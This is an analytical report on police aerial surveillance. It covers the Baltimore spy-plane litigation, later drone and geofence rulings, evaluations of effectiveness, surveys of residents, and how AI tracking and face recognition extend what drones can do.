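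*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) turned that view into law. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained phone company records of a suspect's location without a warrant. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements" and that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It stressed that the records let police trace past movements and covered everyone with a phone, so police did not have to choose a suspect in advance. The Court left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant, and said it was not questioning ordinary security cameras.

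That seven-day line is why PSS, the company that flew Baltimore's planes, limited its supplemental requests to four days.

### Baltimore's first two rulings

Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a Baltimore group that campaigns for the city's Black residents, sued with two activists on April 9, 2020. One of the activists, Erricka Bridgeford, visits the scenes of shootings soon after they happen, so she was more likely than most residents to be among the people analysts tracked from crime scenes.

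That same day, the trial judge, Richard Bennett, barred the planes from collecting images until he could hold a hearing. On April 24 he lifted the bar and refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the program while the case went on. He reasoned that the program was just short-term tracking in public, because the images showed people only as dots and the planes did not fly at night, so police could not follow anyone from one day to the next.

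The activists appealed, and in November 2020 a three-judge panel agreed with Bennett, two to one. According to a summary of the Fourth Circuit litigation, the majority, led by Judge Harvie Wilkinson, thought the activists would probably lose even if the judges weighed privacy against public safety, because Baltimore's murder rate was so high. The majority also rejected their claim that the planes violated their First Amendment right to associate. Chief Judge Roger Gregory dissented, citing what the planes could reveal about a person over time.

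On June 24, 2021, the judges who reheard the case reversed the panel's decision by eight votes to seven. Gregory wrote the majority opinion.

### Why the case was not moot

The judges first had to decide whether the case was moot, meaning that no court order could help the side that won. By then the planes had stopped flying, the city had canceled the contract and PSS had deleted most of the images.

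The majority held that the case was still live because the activists had asked for an order against "accessing" the images as well as against the flights. The police still had the remaining images and reports on about 200 cases, roughly 150 of which were open investigations. The majority added that the city was legally free to restart the flights. When a judge asked whether the program could return, the city's lawyer had answered, "Not under this Mayor." The judges also noted that the police commissioner had gone from doubting the program to sponsoring it in two months.

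If PSS had deleted all its data, the majority would have lost its main reason for hearing the case. So the long retention that the auditors criticized is probably why the court ruled on wide-area imaging at all.

### Why eight judges called it a search

The majority's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Under *Carpenter*, people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, even in public.
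2. The planes photographed everyone outdoors for up to 12 hours a day, and PSS kept the images for at least 45 days. Police could therefore go back over six weeks of anybody's daytime movements, as if they had put an ankle monitor on every resident.
3. Gaps in the record do not change this. The GPS device in *Jones* recorded only driving, and the phone records in *Carpenter* placed the suspect only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. Analysts could also follow a dot to a house in the evening and pick it up there the next morning.
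4. Police could turn dots into names. The activists had submitted a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random points were enough to single out 95% of them. Baltimore's police also had street cameras and license plate readers linked to the planes.
5. Because the images made these deductions possible, police conducted a search whenever they accessed them, and they needed a warrant.

The study supports the majority's conclusion less than it appears to, because four points can single out one trail among 1.5 million without revealing whose trail it is. But in Baltimore police got the name from the cameras, so the conclusion holds without the study.

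The ruling covered both tracking from a crime scene, which the city had approved, and the supplemental requests, which started elsewhere. Gregory mentioned two of the audit's examples only in a footnote. The judges focused on what the system could do, and on that reasoning the program would have lost even if the police had followed their contract perfectly. The city's voluntary limits carried little weight because the city could have agreed at any time to night flights and sharper pictures.

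### The dissenters' case

Wilkinson wrote the main dissent, and other dissenters joined all or part of it. His strongest objection was that the majority had replaced the findings of the trial judge, Bennett, with its own guesses about how the planes worked: "Facts in our profession are rocks, and the majority rules on sand." Bennett had had a few weeks and fewer than 100 pages of documents when he declined to stop a program that had not yet flown. An appeals court normally overrules such a decision only if it was an abuse of discretion. Wilkinson wanted to send the case back so that Bennett could find out what the police had actually done.

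Wilkinson was right that the record was thin, but a fuller record would have hurt the city's case because it would have included evidence that analysts traced a car on three separate days.

He also argued that *Carpenter* did not apply. The phone records in that case gave police about 101 locations a day at the touch of a button, while an analyst needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of someone's movements. If police may photograph a backyard from 1,000 feet, he saw no reason they could not photograph people who appear as dots on a public street. The majority replied that the older flights were single operations against particular targets, whereas these planes recorded a whole city. That difference is real, and it favors ordinary police drones. His point about labor is harder to dismiss, but it holds only while tracking remains slow.

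Wilkinson also compared the planes to drunk-driving checkpoints, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1990 even though police stop drivers there without suspicion. He wrote that analysts likewise followed whoever happened to be at the scene of a shooting, rather than people the police were already pursuing. The comparison works quite well for tracking from crime scenes, but it fails for the supplemental requests, in which detectives chose a particular car or house.

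The dissenters also worried that if judges forbid blurry pictures from planes, cities may buy more ground cameras, which reveal more. Chicago's police had at least 35,000 that officers could watch in real time and zoom. Wilkinson also thought voters should decide, and he noted that the governor, business leaders and a convention of more than 100 churches had supported the planes. A new mayor had then ended the program without a court order. Wilkinson had a point, though the City Council had never voted on the planes.

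Judge Albert Diaz, who dissented only because he thought the case was moot, called the constitutional issue "close".

### How much the facts mattered

The panel had counted the 45-day limit on keeping images among the safeguards because PSS would eventually delete them, but the full court used the limit to measure how far back police could look. If PSS had deleted every image after a day, the majority would have had a much harder case, because an analyst could then have followed someone for an afternoon at most, as a detective in a car might.

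The number of days tracked mattered just as much in a case where one vote would have changed the result. If every track ended at nightfall, as Bennett found, the police had at most 12 hours of anyone's movements, which is closer to the tracking in *Knotts* than in *Carpenter*. If analysts could resume a track in the morning, they could piece together someone's habits.

Bennett issued the injunction on November 29, 2021, and the two sides settled in February 2022. The police agreed never to resume the program and to erase its data. They could keep using existing reports only in prosecutions already under way on the day of the ruling. They also paid the activists' lawyers $99,000. The city did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling binds only the federal courts of Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

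### A drone in Michigan, a zoom lens in Alaska

State courts have heard cases closer to what an ordinary department does. In Michigan, Long Lake Township flew a drone over Todd and Heather Maxon's wooded property to photograph what it considered a junkyard, then sued them for violating the zoning ordinance and an earlier settlement. According to Bond Case Briefs' *Long Lake Township v. Maxon* (2024), the trial judge let the township use the photographs, but the Court of Appeals reversed that decision. The state supreme court told the Court of Appeals to reconsider, and the Court of Appeals then sided with the township.

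On May 3, 2024, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 7–0 for the township. The justices wrote that they "decline to address" whether the drone flights were a search, Insurance Journal's *Michigan Supreme Court Rules Against Couple in Drone Surveillance Case* (2024) reported. They held that the exclusionary rule, under which courts throw out evidence that police obtained illegally, did not apply to a civil case about zoning and nuisance. They reasoned that excluding the photographs would hamper the township's enforcement of its rules without doing enough to deter illegal searches. The Institute for Justice, which represented the Maxons, objected in *Michigan Supreme Court Creates Giant Loophole for Warrantless Surveillance* (2024) that officials could now break the law deliberately and still use the evidence.

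The ruling is narrower than it sounds, because residents can still sue over the flight itself, as the Sonoma plaintiffs did. But it matters for mission creep because officials who expand drone use from investigating crimes to looking for junk and sheds also move from criminal cases, where courts may exclude illegally obtained evidence, to civil ones, where Michigan courts can still use it.

*Peeping Town* (Massa, January 2025) states that no court had considered drones under the Fourth Amendment before this case, and Michigan's highest court ultimately did not decide the question.

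Alaska's supreme court gave a much clearer answer in March 2024, though in a case about a plane. State troopers had flown over John McKelvey's wooded land with a telephoto lens, acting on a 2012 tip that he was growing marijuana near Fairbanks. According to EFF, the state argued that small planes are common in Alaska, that anyone can buy such a lens and that aerial images of the land already existed. Similar arguments, which follow the logic of *Ciraolo*, have worked elsewhere.

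In *State of Alaska v. McKelvey* (2024), the Alaska Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to photograph someone's property from the air with a high-powered lens. The justices reasoned that such surveillance could discourage people from using their own yards, and that this harm outweighed its usefulness to police. They relied on the state's constitution, which can give more protection than the U.S. Constitution, so police in Alaska must follow a stricter rule than the federal one in *Ciraolo*.

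No justice dissented, and two wanted to go further and require a warrant for any targeted surveillance of a home from the air, with or without a zoom lens. The state's public safety department told the Juneau Empire (*Alaska Supreme Court bars police zoom lens aerial photos*) that it expected no effect on its drones and had followed the same limits for nearly five years. That may well be true, since state law already restricted police drones.

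### Two hours of phone data

The Supreme Court returned to location tracking on June 29, 2026, in a case about phones that may matter a good deal for aerial surveillance. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police had no suspect and obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to list the phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

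The method resembles the one Baltimore's analysts used. Both involved starting with everyone near a crime, following the people who looked interesting, and then identifying them. The lower courts were just as divided, with the Fourth Circuit splitting seven to seven on whether police had conducted a search.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices said police had conducted a Fourth Amendment search by obtaining two hours of cellphone location data. The government had argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. Justice Elena Kagan answered for the majority that a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally takes less time than that, and that the Fourth Amendment applies from the start, not only after police have gone too far. She wrote that a short request is no real limit if police can pick the exact two hours they want from a complete record.

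| Case | What police used | Period | Detail of the record | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Beeper in a car | One trip | Officers had to follow the car | No |
| *Jones* (2012) | GPS device on a car | 28 days | Within 50 to 100 feet | Yes, because of the trespass |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone company records | 7 days | About 101 locations a day | Yes |
| Baltimore (Fourth Circuit, 2021) | Photographs from planes | 45 days or more, daytime only | One image a second | Yes, 8–7 |
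| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google's records | 2 hours | One location every two minutes, within 20 meters | Yes |

*Chatrie* supports the Baltimore majority on the question of duration. Neither the 12-hour limit, on which the dissenters had relied heavily, nor PSS's four-day cap would now reassure a police lawyer. The cap made sense only while seven days was the known threshold for legal risk.

The ruling's treatment of place gives supporters of aerial surveillance an argument. Kagan did not overrule *Knotts* but distinguished it, partly because the beeper in that case followed a car only on public roads, while a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. She called the limit to public roads crucial to the *Knotts* decision. Baltimore's planes lost sight of people when they went indoors, so a city that wanted such planes again could argue that it was only watching the streets.

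Privacy advocates reply that a warrant requirement for phones inside a clinic means little if police can freely track everyone who enters and leaves it. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) make this argument in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* and expect judges to accept it. But they list drones, especially those that automatically follow a person, among the technologies whose status remains uncertain. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* for different reasons, asked by contrast why following someone digitally for an hour or two is a search when an officer may tail the same person for just as long.

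The next court disputes will probably be about license plate readers, which record only cars on public roads. *Visible Policing*, a 2021 article in the California Law Review, found that courts had consistently refused to call the use of plate readers a search. The NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from a national association of defense lawyers, now urges members to argue again that it is one. *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology*, by Flock Safety, which sells plate readers, correctly notes that the justices did not mention the technology.

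The law has changed little for a DFR drone that films a street for ten minutes after a 911 call. Because the flight is short, the street is public, and the drone records only the places it visits, a judge would probably see it as closer to the surveillance in *Ciraolo* and *Knotts* than to Baltimore's planes. Most of the flights in Chula Vista's log are of this kind, including those to noise complaints.

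### What a lawsuit can do about mission creep

Court rulings change what police and their contractors do, sometimes before anyone sues. *Carpenter*, for example, led PSS to adopt its four-day cap. A lawsuit can also bind future officials, which an election cannot do. Even if Baltimore's next mayor supports the planes, the police have signed an agreement never to bring back that program, and a federal judge can enforce it.

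Litigation also brings out facts, but not always. The *Chatrie* case showed that police first asked Google for further data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In Chula Vista, Castañares's suit over drone video led a judge to correct some of the police's labels. But in Baltimore the supplemental requests never entered the record, because they began after the activists had sued. Judges can miss any expansion that begins after the complaint, unless someone like the auditors is watching.

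Delay is another weakness. McKelvey's case took almost 12 years from the tip to the final ruling, and Chatrie's took seven years from the robbery. Baltimore's case took only 14 months from the complaint to the full court's decision, but the planes flew for just six months. The activists twice asked the appeals court to speed up the case. The city opposed both requests, and the court granted only the first. The injunction came 13 months after the last flight.

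Courts can act quickly. On the day the activists sued, Bennett stopped the planes from collecting images, and France's highest administrative court halted the Paris drones within weeks. How quickly a court acts depends largely on whether a judge is willing to act before the factual record is complete, which the Baltimore dissenters thought a judge should not do.

Companies sometimes act before courts do. Google stopped keeping this location data on its own servers in July 2025, almost a year before the ruling, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, cited Google's change as a reason not to hear the case. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Regulating Police Technology* warns that companies now set many of the limits on police but are not accountable to voters. Companies can also reverse these choices at any time.

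Someone whom analysts followed home and ruled out has no way of knowing it, and so no reason to sue. People charged with a crime do find out, but they may gain nothing by challenging the search. Chatrie may stay convicted, because courts usually admit evidence if police relied in good faith on a warrant (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). In *Democratic Policing*, Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015) complained that the United States relies mainly on judges to regulate police after the fact, instead of on rules that the public has debated. Barry Friedman's center later audited Baltimore's planes.

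Constitutional cases also do not address mission creep, because whether a use was approved does not affect the constitutional question. If a department promises to use its drones only for shootings and then sends them to loud parties, a judge applying the Fourth Amendment has no reason to consider the promise. A resident can challenge the change in use itself only under a law that lists the permitted uses, such as Minnesota's, which does not require the person suing to prove that the flight was a search. Baltimore's limits were in a contract between the police and PSS, which residents probably could not have enforced.

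## Evaluations of benefits and surveys of residents

Judges rarely ask whether anyone approved a new use of police aircraft, so the decision to allow one usually falls to a council, a police chief or a funder, who will mostly want to know whether the aircraft work. When Oceanside's police wanted their first drone as first responder (DFR), they told the city council that drones elsewhere resolved more than 20% of 911 calls without an officer going to the scene. Police1 reported that the council voted unanimously to buy one. Weak results can stop a program from spreading. In January 2021, the philanthropy that had paid for Baltimore's planes declined to pay for the same company's planes over St. Louis.

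Police departments produce most of the figures behind decisions about aerial surveillance. The main exception is Baltimore, where outside researchers studied both the solved cases and residents' opinions.

### Solved cases in Baltimore

The Police Foundation (now the National Policing Institute) reviewed Baltimore's 2016 flights. Its report, *A review of the Baltimore Police Department’s use of persistent surveillance* (2017), concluded that wide-area imaging could help police solve more crimes at lower cost, but that it should be evaluated more rigorously before American police used it on a larger scale.

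According to RAND's preliminary findings on the 2020 pilot, the planes provided evidence in only 10% of the crimes they were supposed to help solve. The planes flew only by day, and PSS, the company that ran them, never used more than two at a time.

To test whether the aerial evidence helped, the researchers first excluded every crime that police had solved within a day. Many of Baltimore's solved crimes end in an arrest at the scene or soon afterward, without any need for aerial evidence, so including them would have made the cases without it look easier to solve than they were. Among the remaining cases, police solved those with aerial evidence at a rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. The difference was statistically significant, and RAND estimated that the planes may have helped solve 11 more crimes.

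Those two numbers imply about 11 / 0.07, or 157, cases with aerial evidence. Baltimore had 981 crimes of the listed types in the first 112 days, so it probably had about 1,600 over the whole pilot. Eleven more solved cases would raise the share solved by about 0.7 percentage points. The flights cost $3.7 million, or about $340,000 for each additional solved case. Many residents might think that a fair price for solving a murder, but some of the 11 cases were probably robberies.

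The Baltimore Police Department had published a cruder comparison in September 2020. It counted arrests through August 20 and did not exclude the quick cases.

| Crime | Cases with aerial evidence | Ended in arrest | Other cases | Ended in arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 22 | 27.3% | 99 | 16.2% |
| Shooting | 27 | 22.2% | 197 | 10.2% |
| Armed robbery | 46 | 8.7% | 448 | 14.7% |
| Carjacking | 12 | 25.0% | 130 | 16.9% |
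| All | 107 | 17.8% | 874 | 14.2% |

The overall gap is 3.6 points, or about four arrests, with a standard error of about 3.9 points, so it could easily be chance. The gap had been 4.8 points in an earlier count with three weeks' less data. In the Baltimore Sun article *Baltimore Police releases report on aerial surveillance test*, Prudente called the planes "a slight aid" based on that earlier figure, while police commanders said they were drawing no conclusions. For armed robbery, the most common crime on the list, police made arrests less often when they had aerial evidence, possibly because officers catch many robbers on the spot.

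### Why the gap might mislead

RAND's comparison is better than the police's, but several things could still have inflated its result. The planes recorded only daytime crimes, which probably have more witnesses and clearer street camera footage than crimes at night. The police listed this difference among the questions they wanted researchers to answer, along with whether detectives would have solved the same cases without the planes.

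Supplemental requests, which account for at least nine of the first 107 cases, are another problem. Detectives who named a car or a house to track already had a lead, and cases with a lead are easier to solve. If RAND counted these as cases with aerial evidence, it credited the planes with some of the work that detectives had already done.

PSS's analysts also searched street cameras for the detectives who received aerial images. Other detectives had to do this themselves, if they had time. Part of the 7 points may therefore come from the extra staff reviewing ground cameras, which the city could have paid for without any planes. A fairer test would have given some detectives the analysts but not the aerial images.

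Other problems lower the estimate. The program was new and had too few planes, clouds often blocked its view, and many cases were still open when RAND counted them. A mature program might have done better.

RAND also wanted to know whether the program affected cases that never received aerial evidence, since criminals might have waited for dark and detectives might have gained or lost time for other work. *Evaluating Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Program* is an interim report. RAND planned a citywide assessment for April 2022 but does not seem to have published it, so the 11 cases remain a provisional estimate that nobody has publicly confirmed or withdrawn.

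The findings came too late to affect Baltimore's decision. Mayor Scott had said in December 2020 that he had no interest in the flights, according to iNFOnews, a Canadian news site. The findings may have mattered in St. Louis, where the Board of Aldermen was close to a final vote on hiring PSS. The day before RAND published, Arnold Ventures (2021) said that after 11 months of work and "preliminary research" it would invest no further. It didn't say the results were weak, so it is unclear how much they influenced its decision.

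Arnold Ventures paid for both the flights and RAND's evaluation, which would be more worrying if RAND had reported strongly favorable results. Morgan State University was to conduct a separate quantitative evaluation funded by another foundation.

### What departments report about drones

Most figures on DFR programs come from the departments that run them. All of those in this table do.

| Program | Calls | Drone arrived first | No officer needed at the scene |
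|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, 2018 to May 2026 | More than 25,000 | 17,170, or about 69% | 4,629, or about 19% |
| Brookhaven, 2024 | More than 1,700 | 72% | – |
| Yucaipa, first two weeks | 114 | 71% | – |
| Fresno, from March 23, 2026 | 275 | – | About 20% |

The Chula Vista figures are from DroneXL (2026) and the Fresno ones from The Fresno Bee's *Calif. Police Department Expands Drone Program to Assist Officers* (2026). The two departments' figures are similar, which makes it quite believable that a drone launched from a roof usually arrives before a patrol car.

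How much time the drones save is less clear. When Chula Vista's drones arrived first, they took 97 seconds on average. But Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gave their average response time for 911 calls as four to five minutes, compared with six to nine for officers. The 97-second average excludes flights on which an officer arrived first, but that can't explain the whole difference, because those 31% of flights would have to average nearly 11 minutes, a long time for a drone in a city of that size. The 97 seconds is probably measured from takeoff and the longer time from when the call comes in. Callers care about the time from the call, and by that measure the drones are a few minutes faster than officers.

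A call counted as "no officer needed" can still take an officer's time. In Oceanside, the police chief told KPBS, an officer controls the drone, so the time saved is the patrol unit's minus the pilot's. The counts also don't show what would have happened without a drone. If patrol officers would have been too busy to attend some of these calls, the drone saved no trips on those calls, though it may have given the callers better service.

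None of these figures measures outcomes such as injuries, use of force or wrongful stops, although reducing them is the strongest reason police give for flying. These outcomes would be hard to measure in a small city because shootings by police are rare.

Departments also announce success very early. Twenty days into its program, a California sheriff's station wrote in *Drone Pilot Program Launched in Yucaipa Enhances Public Safety and Operational Efficiency* (Yucaipa Station, 2026) that the drones had "already demonstrated" their value. To its credit, the notice also says that drones fly only to calls for service and do no random patrols, a limit that could later be checked. In Oregon, the drone maker Skydio supplied the Washington County sheriff's two test drones for free, according to OPB's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office is testing drones as first responders* (2026). The sheriff's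 office reported response times of 45 to 120 seconds. There is no reason to doubt these times, but Skydio presumably expected the trial to go well when it supplied the drones.

### Oceanside's pilot

Oceanside shows how a pilot becomes a larger program. The council approved it in April 2025, and a $264,816 state grant covered the drones, software and staff, according to KPBS's *'Officer in the Sky'*. In August the Oceanside Police Department (2025) announced a 13-month trial in which one drone would fly from a downtown roof to calls about criminal activity, missing people and other emergencies.

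*Oceanside looks to expand Drone as First Responder program, despite privacy concerns* (Nguyen, 2026) reported on September 1, 2026, before the 13 months were over, that the city wanted to expand the program. Privacy experts acknowledged some benefits but wanted a robust public discussion first. By the end of the month, police had announced two more drones. The pilot had halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026).

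Halving response times is impressive if officers arrive in half the time. If the drone's arrival counts as the response, the reduction means only that a camera arrives sooner. An earlier camera is still useful on a call about a man with a gun, but a heart attack patient needs someone there to give treatment.

The department produced this figure itself, and the drone covered only part of the city. An outside researcher could have compared it with results for the same kinds of call in the rest of Oceanside over the same months. The expansion looks harmless in terms of mission creep, because it adds drones for the same kinds of call.

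### San Francisco's coin

San Francisco's police designed a much better study, *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026). Coles registered it before it began, which makes it harder for a department to hide a disappointing result. Coles works for the department, so the study is not independent either.

The plan was to use drones to clear lower-priority calls in one police district from May 18 to August 31, 2026. When a call of an approved type came in, the pilot would flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone. Coles would then compare how long callers waited, how long each call took to clear and how it ended, both within that district and with a second district that had no drones.

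The coin flip removes the main weakness of the other figures, which is that pilots who choose their own calls will naturally pick those where a drone is likely to help. Flipping a coin spreads easy and hard calls evenly. The department expected about 2,500 calls a month, which over three months should be enough to detect a difference of three or four percentage points in the share of calls with a given outcome. But the pilots flip the coin themselves, and one who thinks a call needs a drone may be tempted to flip again. Assigning calls by computer would have reduced that risk.

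Coles's list of outcomes covers efficiency and officer safety, but not how many bystanders the drones filmed or what residents thought of a drone arriving instead of an officer. Since the stated aim was to inform decisions about expansion, commanders would learn about the benefits but very little about the drawbacks.

The trial was itself also a new use. It started six weeks before the department published a draft policy that would let pilots close a call without any officer going to the scene. It is unclear whether the policy the Board of Supervisors approved in 2024 already allowed this. If it did not, the trial was an unapproved expansion, however well designed.

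### What Baltimore's residents thought

The University of Baltimore surveyed residents twice, also with money from Arnold Ventures. For the first survey, Cotten and colleagues sampled 32,000 addresses, about three-quarters of them in areas with high crime and poverty, because the planes would affect people there most. They reused most of that sample for the second survey.

| | June 2 to July 17, 2020 | March 6 to May 2, 2021 |
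|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 844 | 356 |
| Question | Do you support the program? | Would you support continued use of the planes? |
| Asked of | The 61% who had heard of it | Apparently everyone |
| Yes | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| No | About 27% | 28.1% |
| Not sure | About 9% | 6.5% |

The questions are paraphrased. The two support figures are similar, but they describe different groups, and the researchers warned that too few people had answered the second survey for a statistical comparison. Only 2% of those they tried to reach took part. At launch, about a third of all respondents (55% of 61%) had both heard of the planes and supported them. The University of Baltimore's announcement, *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation* (2020), described this fairly cautiously as "some support".

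Support varied most by age. At launch, about 35% of people aged 18 to 34 supported the planes, compared with 62% of those aged 35 to 64 and 74% of older people. White respondents and those with college degrees were less likely to support them. White respondents also tended to see the planes as a greater violation of privacy than Black respondents did, in both high-crime and low-crime areas. Supporters could reasonably cite these racial differences, since the planes mostly flew over Black neighborhoods. But the group that sued to stop the flights campaigns for Black residents, so opinion among Black residents was also divided.

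The people who answered were older than the city as a whole, which exaggerates support. In the other direction, about 9% of those in the launch figure gave none of the three answers, and leaving them out raises support to about 60%. Suppose that a third of Baltimore's adults are under 35 and a fifth are 65 or older. The launch survey's rates by age would then give

0.33 × 35% + 0.47 × 62% + 0.20 × 74% ≈ 55%,

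so the two corrections roughly cancel out. A modest majority is a fair estimate for the sort of people who answer surveys. Nobody knows whether the rest of the city agreed.

About 45% of respondents who knew of the program thought the footage could identify a person, and 56% thought the planes could track someone in real time. Cotten and colleagues call these beliefs false and suggest that better information might ease worries about privacy. This is only half right. The aerial footage could not show a recognizable face, but analysts routinely got one from a street camera, so residents who expected the planes to help police identify people were correct. The belief about real-time tracking was wrong for 2020 but nearly true of the 2016 flights.

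*Community Perceptions, Concerns for Privacy, and Support for Law Enforcement Use of Aerial Surveillance* (Nader, Wasileski and Poteyeva, 2025) analyzed answers from 769 Baltimore residents. Fear of crime and opinions of the police affected support. People who worried more about privacy were less likely to support the planes and also thought them less effective. Privacy concerns have no obvious bearing on how well a plane helps solve murders, so people's views on whether surveillance works may partly reflect whether they like it. Public opinion is therefore poor evidence of effectiveness, and good evaluation results may not win over people who object to being watched.

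### Consent to one use and consent to another

At launch, respondents supported using the planes for homicides (65%), armed robberies (63%), shootings (61%) and carjackings (60%), all somewhat above the 55% who supported the program. Some people who opposed the program still supported using it for crimes such as homicide. Support therefore seems to depend on what people have in mind when they answer, so a council can infer little about support for using planes against illegal dumping from the 65% who approve of using them for homicides.

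The launch survey closed on July 17, 2020, the first of the three days on which analysts traced one car to 11 stops. Three days later, the police told PSS to suspend deletion. Respondents therefore could not have consented to either practice. The published report on the survey, dated December 2020, still describes tracking from crime scenes and a 45-day limit on keeping images, although the Policing Project's audit had come out a few weeks earlier.

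A survey experiment would directly measure how the purpose of the surveillance affects support. Researchers would give everyone the same description of the planes, but tell a random half that analysts follow people leaving a shooting and the other half that analysts record who visits a suspect's relatives. Because of the random assignment, any large difference in support would come from the purpose. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 385 people in each half, or 770 in total, fewer than the 844 in the launch survey.

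Even a large majority in a survey would not authorize an expansion that had not been approved. The Board of Estimates had the power to approve Baltimore's program, and its members can at most learn from a survey what residents would accept. Public meetings give a different impression from surveys. CalMatters described an intense backlash in California in October 2026 over warrantless surveillance and the role of companies. People who come to meetings to object are not a random sample, and neither were the 2% who answered in Baltimore, but the objectors have usually read the policy.

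### Protest and speech

Surveillance may also keep people from protesting or speaking, which is much harder to count because researchers have to find people who stayed at home. Baltimore's planes recorded major Black Lives Matter protests in 2020, according to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit. The protests went ahead, but that doesn't show how many people avoided them. The Policing Project had planned to examine the implications for First Amendment rights, and its audit recommended extra protection for protests.

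The university's surveys covered neighborhoods, the planes and the police, so they bear on this only indirectly. Support was lowest among young people, which Cotten and colleagues linked to the protests against police violence that young people often led. Respondents in both surveys were generally willing to report crimes and work with police, so there is no sign that the planes destroyed cooperation, but without a survey from before the flights, nobody can tell whether it fell.

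The Alaska judges' worry that aerial surveillance could keep people out of their own yards is plausible, but it was a prediction. Researchers could test something similar by inviting randomly chosen residents to a public meeting or march, telling half of them that police will film it from a drone, and comparing how many from each group come. Asking people whether they would come is cheaper but less reliable, since people often misjudge what they would do.

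Nader and colleagues recommend that police examine public support before a program starts. In Baltimore, the first survey began on June 2, 2020, a month after the flights started.

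## How AI changes what aerial surveillance can do

Baltimore's residents were judging a system in which a person tracked movement by clicking on a dot once for every second. Police drones now come with software that does much of this work, and a city that flew wide-area planes again could use similar software on the images. This matters for mission creep because software reduces the work each extra use requires, and companies can add functions to aircraft that a city has already approved.

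### What the software does

Automated flight is in everyday use. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the city's police drones fly themselves from docks to the address a 911 caller gave, where one of the department's 13 certified pilots can take over. A person usually decides whether to launch. Flock Safety's *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025) announced that patrol officers can launch and fly a drone from a phone, and that a pilot with the right FAA waiver can control up to four drones at once.

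Other limits on flying are weakening too. Baltimore's analysts lost track of everyone at nightfall, but in October 2024 police in Campbell, California, announced that they had the first FAA approval to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight at night, according to EFF. BRINC (2026), a drone maker, says its new dock swaps the battery and relaunches the drone in under 40 seconds, while current models must charge for at least half an hour. In September 2026 Skydio announced a fixed-wing drone that can fly anywhere within 30 miles of its dock, DroneLife reported. That range covers about 2,800 square miles, roughly 30 times the area of Baltimore.

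Following a person or vehicle automatically is newer. In December 2025 Skydio (2025) gave its docked drones a test version of a function that locks the camera onto someone in the live video, predicts where they will reappear if the camera briefly loses them, and can fly after them. It follows only from above about 60 feet and at up to 36 miles per hour, which is too slow to keep up with a car on a highway, and the drone may spin when the subject is directly underneath. Flock sells a similar function for vehicles. New York's 2026 policy already allows police to use object recognition in pursuits.

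Neither company's announcement gives an error rate, so the best evidence comes from academic tests. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 150 papers. Software trained on photographs taken from the ground lost 30 to 50% of its accuracy at finding people in aerial images. Systems that recognize the same person in a second camera's footage also became less accurate, with one falling from 94% to 63% and another from 85% to 42%. Most of these models are several years old, so current ones should do better, but the drop shows why results from street cameras don't carry over to drones.

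Drones that can read license plates are on sale and probably in use. With Flock's version, the pilot zooms in on a plate and the software checks it against lists of wanted vehicles while the drone keeps flying. In September 2025, EFF reported that not every Flock drone was running the feature and that police in Redondo Beach, California, planned to switch it on. According to TechSpot, by August 2026 Flock had more than 200 drone customers, some of them private companies, and its newest drone could read a plate from 2,000 feet away. Skydio advertises a range of 800 feet. Both ranges are the manufacturers' best-case figures, and they don't measure how often the software misreads a plate.

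EFF warned that drones could soon record every car along their route. Flock describes a much narrower use, in which its product checks a particular license plate when a pilot zooms in on it. But the two uses differ in the software's settings, and the camera could supply images for either.

Searching video by written description is further from ordinary drone work. Nguyen and colleagues explain that researchers have built systems that search several cameras for a person who matches a description. The accuracy figures above come from older systems. Searching for cars by description is nearly routine, because plate readers also record make, model, color, dents and bumper stickers. Police can store and analyze drone video like any other video, so they could run the same searches on it.

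### Faces from above

Face recognition is the function people fear most, and the one for which altitude matters most. New York's police can already run stills from drone video through their face recognition software. Philadelphia's directive bans using drones for face recognition, and Minnesota requires a warrant for it.

*Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026) tested face recognition on photographs taken from drones at very low heights. The software named the right person about 70% of the time from 3 meters up, 51% from 4 meters and 40% from 5 meters. It had only 11 people to choose from, so guessing would have been right 9% of the time. Using AI to reconstruct a frontal view of each face first raised accuracy by up to 82% over those baselines. Police drones fly far higher than 5 meters, but a zoom lens makes up for much of the distance, and a more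 distant drone can view a face from a flatter angle.

A more realistic test appears in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which describes FarSight, a system built for a US intelligence program on recognizing people from long distances and raised positions, including drones. It combines the face with body shape and the way a person walks. The researchers compared videos with about 880 enrolled people and measured two quite different things:

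- When the person was certainly among those enrolled and the software could offer 20 candidates, the right one was on the list 95.5% of the time if the face was visible, and 91% if it wasn't.
- When the software had to decide for itself whether somebody was enrolled, and the researchers allowed it to raise a false alarm for 1% of strangers, it missed 44.9% of the enrolled people whose faces were visible and 69.3% of the others.

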